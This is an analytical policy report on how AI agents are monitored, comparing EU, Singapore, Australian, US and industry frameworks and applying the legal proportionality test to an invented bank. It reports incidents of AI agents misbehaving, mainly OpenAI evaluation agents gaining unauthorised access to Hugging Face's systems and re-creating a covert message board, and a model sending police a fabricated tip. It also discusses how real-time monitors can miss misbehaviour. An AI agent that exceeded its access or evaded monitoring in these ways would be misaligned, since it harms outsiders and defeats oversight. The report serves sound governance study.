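# Monitoring AI agents: matching intensity to risk and telling operators they are watched

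## AI agents, their operators and the forms of monitoring

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment system, with limited human supervision. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and move money. Agents sometimes do things that nobody wanted, and holding a person or company responsible first requires finding out what the agent did. Proposals for assigning responsibility therefore rely on monitoring, which means recording and examining an agent's activity.

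Two principles have emerged for monitoring AI agents. Proportionality means that monitoring should be as intensive as the risk warrants and no more burdensome than necessary. Transparency means that whoever monitors an agent should tell its operator, the organisation that runs it, and give some account of what they watch and why. How well either principle works depends a great deal on who does the monitoring and by what method.

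### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

An AI agent is built around a language model, the same sort of system that powers a chatbot. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a legal study, describes what developers add to the model. Planning routines break a large task into smaller ones. External memory stores information the agent will need later. Tools connect the model to other software, so it can query a search engine, open a company's files or use someone's credentials to complete a financial transaction. An agent asked to arrange a holiday would have to compare destinations, choose one that fits the budget, book the flights and apply for the visa.

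Kolt gives the example of a phishing campaign, which a chatbot can explain but an agent can carry out. Somebody usually has to read a chatbot's answer and act on it before it affects anyone else. The answer can still be harmful, and its publisher can still be liable. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and, as Schneier recounts in *AI and Liability* (2026), rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. Those users at least had the chance to check, which people affected by an agent's action often don't.

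An AI agent can cause harm with a tool as simple as a web form. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip about an unsolved homicide. Its task, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of those pages belonged to a public site that collects information about unsolved killings. The same text would have been only fiction in a chat, but it did harm because the form sent it to the police. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

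Agents also have to fill in what their instructions leave out. Kolt borrows the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment. The user hasn't said which platform to use, what transactions are acceptable or how the agent may market its products. The agent may decide these things in ways the user would have refused. How much this matters depends on the agent's access and the stakes of its setting, both of which increase potential harm, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

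The examples from here on come from an invented bank that runs three agents. The meeting agent reads transcripts and writes summaries for staff. The refund agent reads customers' complaints and can credit their accounts. The payment agent sends the bank's money to suppliers and other outside accounts. Even if all three ran on the same language model, they would pose quite different risks because they differ in what they can access and do. A colleague may spot an error in a summary, and a mistaken refund costs the bank a modest sum, but the bank may never recover a mistaken payment.

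### The parties

The bank is the operator of all three agents. The model provider is the company that develops the underlying language model and supplies it to the bank. A user is a person who gives an agent instructions or deals with it directly, such as an employee who wants a summary or a customer who wants a refund. An affected outsider is someone who never chose to deal with the agent but bears the consequences, as the Philadelphia police did.

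Two further parties may examine the agents from outside. An independent assessor inspects an agent, or the organisation around it, usually under an agreement with the company concerned. A regulator is a public authority with legal powers to demand information and impose penalties. "Monitoring body" is a general term for anyone who monitors the agents, including the operator.

Here, "operator" means the organisation that runs the agent. The EU's AI Act calls the organisation that uses an AI system the "deployer", and its term "operator" covers deployers as well as providers, importers, distributors and others in the supply chain.

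One company can fill several of these roles. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Singh (2026) points out in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that OpenAI had both developed the models and run the evaluations. It was therefore both model provider and operator. Hugging Face was the affected outsider, and METR, a nonprofit research organisation, later acted as independent assessor.

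### Logging, real-time monitoring, review and audit

Logging is the automatic recording of what an agent receives and does. The log of the bank's payment agent would hold the invoice it read, the payee and amount it entered and the reply from the payment system. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed that both the organisations running agents and the companies supplying their tools keep such logs, mainly so that investigators can work out after an incident what happened and who was involved. A log prevents nothing by itself and is useful only once somebody reads it. It can also lack an essential fact. For example, the refund agent's log will include a customer's claim that a charge was fraudulent, but not whether the claim was true.

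Many agents write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act, and a log can also include this. It is useful evidence of why an agent did something, though Kolt warns that it may not accurately reflect how the agent works.

Real-time monitoring analyses activity as it happens, so that someone can step in. The monitor is now often another AI system. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which a language model reviews an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, and blocks an action before it causes harm. At the bank, such a monitor could hold any transfer to an unfamiliar account until an employee checked it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a more elaborate version for the company's own agents. It begins with probes of the model's internal activity,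 continues with an AI reviewer and automated investigation, and ends with a human response.

Real-time monitors do not catch all misbehaviour. Experiments in *Monitoring Monitorability* showed that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperform those that see only actions, and that leading models are generally but not perfectly monitorable. These results are fairly encouraging, but this level of monitorability may not last. Taylor and colleagues, who track the properties that make agents monitorable, found many of them weakening, some faster than expected. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose contributors include researchers at several AI companies, every known method of overseeing AI lets some misbehaviour through.

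A real-time monitor also has to assess each action using only the information available at that moment. Forty refunds may each look reasonable until someone compares them and notices that they all went to one household. Later review, in which people or software examine the records after the event, can find such patterns. Reviewers may read everything, take a sample or concentrate on the days around an incident. They have time to compare tasks and phone the customer, but they can't undo a payment that has already been made, and a sample may miss an important case.

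The volume of transcripts is also a problem. OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents involved in the Hugging Face breach. Singh reports that METR could use these to reconstruct how the agents had collaborated. But it needed extensive help from AI to analyse the transcripts, and had trouble verifying the results in the time available.

An audit is a structured examination of an agent and the organisation around it, against a stated standard, by people independent of those who run it. An auditor at the bank would ask whether the logs are complete, whether the real-time monitor is switched on, who receives its alerts and what those people have the authority to do. The answers are rarely in the transcripts alone. OpenAI's own retrospective tests indicate that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before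 the Hugging Face breach. That monitoring was not running during the evaluations, and an audit beforehand could plausibly have found this.

Audits are occasional, though, and an auditor sees only what the terms of the engagement allow. METR's investigation covered a single past incident, and its agreed scope excluded OpenAI's planned remedies and the effectiveness of its investigation process. An assessor that depends on a company's goodwill for future work is also not fully independent, even if its staff are honest. METR acknowledged that concern about whether developers would invite it back had influenced some judgements in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions.

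### Who watches whom

The operator has the closest view of its own agents. Chan and colleagues note that whoever runs an agent can see its inputs and outputs by default. An operator such as a bank also knows things that don't appear in any transcript, such as whether a supplier exists or whether a meeting was confidential. It has good reason to watch for losses it would bear itself, but weaker reasons when the loss would fall on somebody else.

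A model provider that monitors its customers' use can watch many customers at once, though it sees less of each one. If the bank's agents run on the provider's servers, the provider can examine the text that passes through and might notice the same fraud at twenty banks before any one of them did. But it has little idea whether a particular payment was owed. OpenAI's account of its monitoring deals mainly with the company's own agents but also covers safeguards on outside use of its Astra model. When an operator downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the provider usually sees nothing.

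An outside body, such as a regulator or assessor, may monitor both the operator and the provider. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urged government agencies to work with developers early to understand how agents behave, and suggested analysing agents' logs as one way to do this. Real logs raise privacy problems, since the bank's would contain a lot of private information about its customers. Researchers had until then avoided these problems by studying test tasks, but the paper suggested that technical methods might make it possible to monitor real agents. An outside body can compare companies and need not share their commercial interests, but without legal powers it sees only what they choose to show it.

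Notice to the operator matters mainly when a provider or an outside body does the monitoring. A bank that monitors its own agents already knows it is doing so, but it may not know that its provider reads the agents' traffic or that a regulator has obtained records from the provider. The bank's employees and customers might also want notice, but that is a separate question.

### What accountability adds to monitoring

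Kolt writes that monitoring identifies problems but does not penalise or prevent them. This is slightly too strong for a monitor that can block a payment, but someone still has to decide what it should block and what happens next. In the Hugging Face incident, detection had little consequence. Weeks before the breach, OpenAI's security responders noticed that agents were using a shared software service as a message board, but advised that the evaluation need not stop. When the agents' activity later disrupted the service, OpenAI took it offline. The people leading that response didn't know about the message board. They fixed the vulnerability they had found, the evaluations resumed, and the agents set up a message board again. Singh's account makes clear that the earlier warning did not reach the people deciding whether to continue.

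An accountability framework is a set of rules that set out who answers for an agent's conduct, to whom, on what evidence and with what consequences. At the bank, such rules might make a named executive answerable to the regulator for the payment agent, require logs that the regulator can inspect, and allow a fine or suspension if the controls prove inadequate. Singh wants something similar inside OpenAI, with a safety team that has the power to refuse a restart and a written record of the reasons for any decision to restart.

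Economists and lawyers have long studied the underlying difficulty as the principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, whose aims may differ and whose conduct the principal cannot fully see. An employer knows less about a job candidate's abilities than the candidate does, and after hiring may still struggle to tell whether the work is good. Finding out costs money, and the cost tends to rise as the work becomes more complex and the agent has more discretion.

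Kolt uses this framework to explain why AI agents are hard to monitor. Even people can rarely be monitored completely. A principal often hires an agent for a skill the principal lacks, and so cannot judge the work. Some decisions, such as an investment adviser's, may be impossible to evaluate when the adviser makes them. AI agents can also act at superhuman speed and scale, and in ways no one would have predicted. Kolt quotes Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who describe human oversight of AI as a tautology because people must supervise systems that exist to improve on human performance. AI monitors might keep pace, but they are open to the same failures as the agents they watch, and a failure could do more damage once everyone relies on them.

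AI agents are in some respects easier to watch than people. Kolt also observes that developers can build them to keep detailed records automatically, and that researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible on people. Reading the records and judging what they mean is therefore probably a bigger obstacle than a shortage of records. Singh argues that adding more agents makes this harder still, because each new record may show nothing about how one agent's actions connect to another's.

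Rewards and penalties, which are among the usual remedies for a principal-agent problem, don't work well on AI agents. An AI agent does not by default value money or freedom, so a bonus or a fine gives it no reason to behave differently, and in many cases the problem is incompetence rather than disloyalty. The law also generally doesn't treat an AI agent as capable of being responsible for its acts. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which Kolt cites, classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The consequences therefore have to fall on people and companies.

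This moves the principal-agent problem up a level. The bank knows far more about its payment agent than the regulator does, and it may prefer not to share some of that knowledge. Anyone monitoring the bank or the provider must consider that company's interests as well as the agent's mistakes. The law has not settled how far each company is accountable. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of the models.

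## What proposals and laws say about monitoring agents

Since 2024, governments, researchers and companies have published a good deal of guidance on monitoring AI agents, most of it voluntary. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which sets legal duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Most of these texts support closer monitoring of riskier agents, but they contain much less about notifying operators. None of their monitoring provisions clearly requires a model provider or regulator to tell operators that it is monitoring their agents.

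### Agent identifiers and the 2024 proposals

*Visibility into AI Agents* proposed agent identifiers, in addition to activity logs and real-time monitoring. An identifier shows other parties that they are dealing with an AI agent, and perhaps which one. For example, when the bank's payment agent sends an order to another bank, the order could carry a short label naming the agent and its operator. A fuller version would link to an "agent card" listing details such as the underlying model, its test results and the tools the agent can use. If people reported a scam, a regulator could match the label on the transactions to the card and ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

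Chan and colleagues did not rank identifiers, real-time monitoring and logs by intrusiveness, and each comes in lighter and heavier versions. A basic identifier shows only that some agent took part, while an agent card can include the user's identity and the goals the user set. A log can be a short summary or a record of everything the agent did. Real-time monitoring can be fairly light, because a monitor can block a harmful action without storing anything. By 2024, some cloud companies offered business customers language models with "no logging", subject to real-time checks for abuse, although Google's version kept logs for 72 hours.

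Chan and colleagues suggested that risk should determine whether monitoring is light or heavy. An agent that trades in financial markets might need monitoring at least as strict as a human trader's. Similarly, they suggested that people who read the records should see only as much as their job requires. Summary statistics would often be enough, and an investigator would need a compelling reason to see records that identify people. The paper offered these ideas as options for further study and did not call for immediate adoption.

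### Who does the monitoring

Most guidance makes the organisation running an agent responsible for monitoring it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. Under the framework, the operator remains accountable for its agents, and its product teams would typically monitor them after launch. If an outside vendor supplied the bank's payment agent, the bank would still be accountable but might see much less of what the agent did. IMDA treats that loss of visibility as a risk factor. It recommends that the bank look for features such as logs of the agent's tool calls and, if the vendor can't offer them, consider keeping the agent away from sensitive data.

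The Australian Government also gives the duty to monitor to the organisation using the agents. An addendum to its technical standard for AI requires government agencies to continuously monitor each agent and the system the agents form together. It also recommends a "control tower", a central system where staff can see which agents are running, what they cost and whether they comply with the rules. This could help with what IMDA calls agent sprawl, where an organisation accumulates agents that nobody manages centrally.

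The AI Act divides responsibility for monitoring between the company that supplies an AI system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, and Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them while they run. Under Article 72, the provider must keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance once it is on the market. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions, report risks and serious incidents, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by complying with existing EU rules on its internal governance.

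Whether these duties apply depends mainly on what the system is for, and they probably would not cover the invented bank's three agents. Under the Act, an AI system that assesses a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but an agent that pays suppliers generally is not, even though it could lose the bank a lot of money within hours.

In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write that no single company can see every sign of trouble, because a harmful pattern may show up partly in the provider's data, partly in the operator's and partly in complaints from the public. As a sign of how much automated monitors miss, they cite work by Yan and colleagues on generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% of incidents. Sidhu and colleagues therefore recommend combining automated detection with reports from users, researchers and business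 partners.

Chan and colleagues saw a role for the companies whose tools agents use. A bank, for example, could refuse instructions from any agent without an identifier from a trusted source. This would put pressure on people who run agents on their own machines, where no provider can watch. But an agent might avoid the check by using the bank's website as a human customer would.

Practitioners in the United States have not settled who should do the monitoring. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, held three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants from government, industry and universities, and its staff reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists responsibility for monitoring among the questions that remained open. Some participants complained that they couldn't see what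 outside applications did with their data. Others asked who could act on a problem once someone found it.

The draft SAFE AI Act in the US would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would be well placed to watch a company that develops models, but would probably learn much less about how a customer such as the bank was using one.

### What sets the intensity

Sidhu and colleagues state the principle of proportionality most directly. Their guideline M1.2 calls for continuous monitoring "proportional to the risk profile of the system and context of operation". Systems in higher risk classes would get more frequent, detailed and comprehensive monitoring. The organisation would write down what each risk tier requires, review these requirements periodically, and update them when the model changes, the system moves to a new setting or new signs of risk appear. For example, if the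 bank allowed its refund agent to approve much larger credits, it would have to reconsider how closely to watch the agent.

The next guideline applies the same idea to the mean time to detection, which is the average time between the start of an incident and its discovery. Each organisation would set a target that reflects the risk and decide in advance what to do if it missed the target, such as calling in outside auditors. The bank might accept taking a week to discover an error in a meeting summary, but only a few minutes to discover a mistaken payment.

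This measure leaves out incidents that nobody discovers, so a bank with poor monitoring could report an excellent figure. This is presumably why Sidhu and colleagues also want organisations to reduce the likelihood of undetected incidents. A bigger limitation is that the guidelines let each organisation choose its own targets and number of tiers, so two banks could both follow them and still monitor identical agents quite differently.

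More monitoring is not always better, because staff who receive more alerts than they can check may start to ignore them. Sidhu and colleagues propose letting organisations filter out duplicate and low-priority alerts, but not alerts in the most severe categories or about new kinds of anomaly.

Sidhu and colleagues cite Article 72 of the AI Act as one source for guideline M1.2, and the two are worded similarly. Article 72 requires the provider's monitoring system to be "proportionate to the nature of the AI technologies and the risks" of the AI system. Article 14 requires human oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which suits agents rather well because it makes autonomy itself a reason for closer oversight. Article 12 is less flexible because it requires every high-risk system to be capable of logging, although the detail depends on the system's purpose.

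IMDA advises operators to give priority to monitoring high-risk activities, such as financial transactions and database changes, and wants human review of alerts to be "proportionate to the risk level". A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one might justify halting the agent until somebody has looked at it. IMDA also lists factors that make an agent riskier, including access to sensitive data and actions that are hard to reverse. It shows how much the setting matters by comparing an agent that carries out financial transactions with one that summarises internal meetings, much like two of the agents at the invented bank.

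In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a Singapore automation company, turned a risk assessment into rules for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check every step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went into the lowest tier. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a selection of them in a biweekly audit. For another 30%, such as diagnosing a failed connection between two systems, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

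Dayos uses risk mainly to decide what an agent may do, and monitoring follows from that. The top tier has no agent activity to monitor. This seems sensible, but it differs from guideline M1.2, which lets a risky agent keep running under closer monitoring. An operator can often choose between restricting an agent and monitoring it more closely. If the bank stopped its payment agent from making large transfers, it could reasonably monitor the agent less.

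Tencent, the Chinese technology company, also adjusts permissions to risk in its coding assistant. The assistant can read files freely but needs a person's approval to edit them, and that approval lasts only for the session. A suspicious command needs fresh approval even if the user has already approved that type of command. In any such system, people can get tired of approving requests and stop reading them, and a reviewer who approves everything within two seconds is probably not providing much oversight. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how quickly they respond.

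The Australian monitoring criteria do not set different levels of monitoring for different levels of risk. Agencies must continuously monitor individual agents, whether an agent pays out grants or drafts agendas. The addendum lists many things this may include, from drift in an agent's goals to high computing costs, so an agency can presumably do less for a simple agent. The criteria give no guidance on when doing less is acceptable.

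One participant at the NIST workshops asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The Australian wording doesn't make this clear, and Rao and colleagues treat it as unresolved, along with whether monitoring should depend on risk at all. Their literature review stopped in June 2025, before Singapore published its framework, so opinion may have changed since. The workshop participants were uncertain partly because of cost. Several said comprehensive monitoring was expensive, and one pointed out that companies have little incentive to build it unless customers will pay for it.

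### Who must receive notice

Most notice duties in these texts concern the use of AI, and few concern monitoring. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Operators must also inform people when certain high-risk systems make, or help make, decisions about them. In both cases the operator gives the notice rather than receiving it.

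An operator covered by the Act would still know that its provider monitors the system, because Article 26 requires the operator to pass relevant information to the provider for the monitoring under Article 72. But none of the four articles places a general duty on the provider to tell the operator what it collects from the operator's use of the system. Nor do they require a regulator to announce that it is examining an operator's agents.

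Singapore's framework comes closer, although it is up to the operator to ask. IMDA advises operators to "require transparency and accountability from external parties", for instance by having vendors disclose how they handle data. IMDA is concerned that an operator may not know what an outside company's agent infers from conversations, or how the agent stores and uses the information. If the bank's model provider read the agents' traffic to look for abuse, it would have to say so to answer the bank's question honestly. A bank that never asked might have to rely on the provider's contract terms.

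IMDA gives much more detail about what users should be told. They should learn at the point of interaction that they are dealing with an agent, and the operator should explain what the agent can do, how it uses their data and whom to contact if it malfunctions. These disclosures do not inform the operator of any outside monitoring of its agents.

Sidhu and colleagues also focus on users. Under their privacy principle, organisations should either get users' informed consent to monitoring that involves their data or rigorously anonymise that data. An organisation could therefore anonymise the data and tell nobody. The guidelines don't include notice to operators, which is understandable because Sidhu and colleagues largely assume that organisations are monitoring their own systems.

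An operator could also learn about monitoring from what its provider publishes. Sidhu and colleagues examined the public safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that seven explicitly described monitoring users. The frameworks varied widely in detail and did not cover everything the companies do internally. The bank might learn from one that its provider monitors customers, but probably not what the provider records or how long it keeps the data.

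Chan and colleagues raised openness about monitoring when they discussed companies that rent out computing power. A handful of these companies dominate the market and could learn a lot about their customers. As one possible remedy, Chan and colleagues suggested exploring more transparency about the data these companies collect and about governments' requests for it. This would help a bank whose regulator had obtained its records from a supplier.

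In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, drafted a scheme for reporting AI incidents called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. (It is separate from the SAFE AI Act.) According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report when an AI system accessed another organisation's systems without permission or breached confidential information. They would also report certain near misses and preserve evidence such as prompts, tool calls and credentials.

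Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send a confidential report to SAFE within four business days. Where appropriate, they would publish preliminary facts within 30 days, and they would give an update on repairs within 90. The scheme would cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach, so a member in OpenAI's position would have to notify Hugging Face promptly, even if it had believed that the agents were operating in a simulation. These notices would help victims, but operators would not learn from them about monitoring that has not yet found a problem.

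Under existing laws, incident reports go to public authorities. Article 73 of the AI Act, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, gives a company 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. The Act defines serious incidents mainly by harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted the same definition.

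### Which texts are binding

The AI Act is binding, but its dates have been unsettled. The text passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, so operators can't safely rely on the 2026 date. The California and New York laws are also binding, but they apply to companies that develop the most powerful models, not to ordinary operators.

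Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, according to Conventus Law, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. After a serious incident, a bank might find it hard to justify having ignored the framework's advice. That advice may change, because the government is reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). In *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, Tan (2026) reports that the digital minister, Josephine Teo, wants a "risk-based and multi-layered approach", so the revised advice will probably still recommend safeguards in proportion to risk.

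The Australian addendum uses "must" for monitoring individual agents and "should" for the control tower. It applies to government agencies, so it places no duty on a private bank. The NIST report sets no requirements. Rao and colleagues point to a White House budget office memorandum with continuous monitoring requirements for US federal agencies. Sidhu and colleagues describe their guidelines as a starting point for aligning different frameworks.

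The Alliance's scheme was still a draft open for comment in August 2026, and it would commit only the organisations that joined. Members would get no formal legal protection for what they disclosed, which could discourage them from reporting their worst incidents. The Alliance expects companies to take part anyway because they already share information about cyberattacks. The SAFE AI Act is also a draft.

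### How the texts compare

Four of the seven texts below explicitly call for proportionality, though they apply it to different things. None explicitly calls for telling operators they are monitored. The AI Act implies some notice by involving operators in the provider's monitoring, and IMDA does so by advising operators to question their vendors.

| Text | Who monitors | What sets the intensity | Who receives notice | Binding? |
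|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Visibility into AI Agents* | Mainly the company running the agent, with help from tool and computing providers | Risk (explicit, for data collection) | Nobody; openness about data collection is an idea to explore | No |
| EU AI Act | Provider and operator | Risk (explicit in Articles 14 and 72) | Workers and people affected by certain decisions; operators only by implication | Yes, for high-risk systems once the duties apply |
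| Rao and colleagues | Open question | Open question | No recommendation | No |
| IMDA | Operator | Risk (explicit, for human review of alerts) | Users; operators should ask their vendors | No |
| Australian Government | Agency using the agents | Continuous monitoring, with no risk scale in the criteria | Nobody, under the monitoring criteria | "Must" for government agencies |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Organisations that develop, supply or run the system | Risk (explicit in guideline M1.2) | Users, unless the organisation anonymises their data | No |
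| Open Secure AI Alliance draft | Members, who report incidents | Type of incident | Organisations that an incident affects | Only on members, if adopted |

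## What proportionality requires

Many of these texts call for monitoring in proportion to risk, but a regulator can't tell from that phrase how much monitoring is too much. Courts have developed a more exact test of whether a public authority has gone too far, and it works fairly well for monitoring AI agents.

Proportionality requires monitoring that matches the risk and avoids unnecessary burdens. The first requirement can be a reason to add monitoring, and the second can be a reason to remove some. The legal test mainly concerns the second.

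### The four-step test

In 2009 the UK Treasury ordered financial firms to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The bank went to court, and in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013) the UK Supreme Court set the order aside. The judges split five to four on whether the order was proportionate, but they agreed on the test. Lord Reed, who dissented on that result, had adapted it from a Canadian case. As the UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) explains, it has four steps:

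1. Legitimate aim: is the objective important enough to justify limiting a protected right?
2. Suitability: does the measure have a rational connection to the objective?
3. Necessity: could the authority have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the objective?
4. Fair balance: do the likely benefits outweigh the harm to the rights of the people affected?

A measure has to pass all four. EU courts use a shorter version, in which a measure must be appropriate, necessary and the least onerous of the suitable options, and its disadvantages must not be disproportionate to its aims. Constitutional courts and international tribunals around the world accept proportionality as a general principle, according to Jackson (2015), although many people see the United States as an outlier.

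The test developed as a control on public authorities. A model provider that reads the bank's traffic under a contract is mostly subject to other rules, such as data protection law, but it could still find the same four questions useful.

### Applying the test to the bank's agents

If the bank's regulator demanded a year of complete logs from the meeting agent, it would receive full transcripts as well as summaries. The transcripts would include discussions of legal advice, takeover plans and employees' health.

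The regulator would first need a legitimate aim, and making sure that the bank keeps accurate records of its decisions would probably qualify. Wanting the logs in case they turn out to be useful probably would not be enough, because nobody could say what the intrusion was for.

Suitability is usually easy to show, since the logs only have to help achieve the regulator's aim. Comparing transcripts with summaries would reveal errors, so the demand for logs would pass this test. The demand would probably fail if the aim were to stop agents from making fraudulent payments, because the meeting agent can't move money.

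The demand is hard to justify as necessary, because the regulator could instead check a random sample of summaries against their transcripts. A sample of 400 would usually be enough to estimate the error rate to within five percentage points, however many meetings the bank held. The regulator could also require the bank to keep the logs and hand over particular ones after a complaint. Courts allow authorities some leeway on necessity because, as the American judge Harry Blackmun observed, a judge can almost always think of something a little less drastic, but asking for 400 transcripts is much less drastic than asking for every recorded meeting in the bank.

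If the regulator wants to find every error, which no sample can do, the demand would probably fail on fair balance. It would catch the last few bad summaries, some of which colleagues would have noticed anyway, but it would expose a year of private conversation.

A demand for all of the payment agent's logs, by contrast, could well pass the four steps. A sample could easily miss the one payment that matters, and the bank may never get that money back. The logs mostly contain invoices, payees and amounts, which are commercially sensitive but much less personal than a meeting transcript.

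A court applying the test can strike down excessive monitoring, but it doesn't order a regulator to monitor more. The reason to watch the payment agent closely comes from the other half of the principle, which matches monitoring to risk. The AI Act combines the two halves in recital 26, under which the type and content of rules should match the "intensity and scope of the risks". *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) traces the recital to the EU treaties' rule on proportionality.

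An EU competition case shows how far an authority can go when it has a specific suspicion. In May 2020 the European Commission, suspecting Facebook of anticompetitive behaviour, demanded all documents written or received by three executives that contained certain search terms. Refusal could have cost the company €8 million a day. Facebook's Irish company, now called Meta Platforms Ireland, objected that the search would capture many irrelevant and private documents.

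The EU's General Court rejected Meta's challenge in its *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20* (2023). The Commission needed only to reasonably suppose that the information might help its investigation, and it had already narrowed an earlier, broader demand. After a judge intervened, it had also agreed to view sensitive personal documents in a virtual data room, where a few investigators would select what they needed with Meta's lawyers present. In February 2026, an adviser to the EU's highest court recommended dismissing Meta's appeals (Foo, 2026, *EU court adviser rejects Meta's fight against EU antitrust demands*).

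The bank's regulator could use the same methods. If it suspected that managers had discussed hiding losses, it could ask for those managers' transcripts, search them for relevant terms and let the bank's lawyers watch the search. Its demand for the whole year's logs looks weak mainly because the regulator suspects nothing in particular.

Proportionality also requires some consistency. The Supreme Court majority objected that the risk Bank Mellat posed was no different from that of comparable banks, and that the Treasury hadn't justified singling it out. Likewise, a regulator that took full logs from one bank would need a reason not to take them from others running the same agent in the same way.

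### How risk-based regulation differs

Proportionality is easy to confuse with risk-based regulation, in which a regulator sends its limited staff to the worst risks. Philip Hampton, a businessman, made an influential case for risk-based regulation in *Reducing administrative burdens* (Hampton, 2005), a review for the UK finance ministry. It covered 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities, which together carried out more than 3 million inspections a year.

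Hampton found that regulators were inspecting the wrong businesses. In 2002–03 local trading standards officers made over 72,000 inspections of low-risk businesses but reached only 60% of high-risk ones. The Environment Agency inspected one pet cemetery eight times a year. After the agency began assessing the risk of each waste site, its annual inspections fell from 125,000 to 84,000. Hampton recommended that every regulator base its inspections on risk and use the time saved to advise businesses.

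This advice is about priorities, so a regulator with unlimited staff wouldn't need it. Proportionality would still prevent that regulator from reading every meeting transcript. A regulator with one inspector might have her spend all her time on payment agents and never check refund agents, even though some checks on them would be proportionate. Proportionality also limits the monitoring of high-priority agents. However dangerous a payment agent is, that danger doesn't justify reading the finance director's private email.

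The two ideas overlap. One of Hampton's principles, "No inspection should take place without a reason", limits what a regulator may do to any business. Ebers, whose research had support from the technology industry body CCIA Europe, sees the AI Act's risk-based approach as a way to put proportionality into practice.

### The burdens of monitoring

Hampton distinguished the cost of meeting a rule from the cost of proving compliance. The bank meets the rule by building a payment agent that verifies each payee, and it proves compliance by storing logs and answering the regulator's questions. People who disagree about how strict the rules should be can still agree that checking shouldn't cost more than necessary.

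The most obvious burden is financial, and it falls unevenly. Hampton cites a survey in which businesses with two employees spent over six hours a month per employee on regulation and paperwork, compared with two hours in businesses with more than 50. A logging duty that is trivial for a large bank could therefore be a serious burden for a small one. Large companies can face heavy demands too. Meta said it had handed over more than a million documents since 2019, according to the Irish Examiner's *EU court rejects Meta challenge against EU antitrust requests for information*.

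Monitoring can also cause delay. If an employee has to approve every payment, suppliers wait and the bank loses much of the benefit of having an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of every step as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends that people intervene at points chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

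The bank may give too little weight to users' loss of privacy because it doesn't bear that loss itself. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* suggests either asking users to donate their data or anonymising it before analysis.

The paper also warns that data on where companies use AI could show competitors which markets to enter. The bank's payment logs would reveal what each supplier charges, so suppliers' trade secrets are at risk too. Promising complete confidentiality is not ideal, because it can set commercial interests against public safety.

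Finally, a body that can see what an agent does gains power over the agent's operator. A provider that reads the bank's traffic could learn enough about its business to compete with it. Records made for one purpose can also be used for another. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a paper funded by Microsoft, describes how evidence of bias that a bank collects for its financial regulator could also expose it to action under the AI Act and data protection law.

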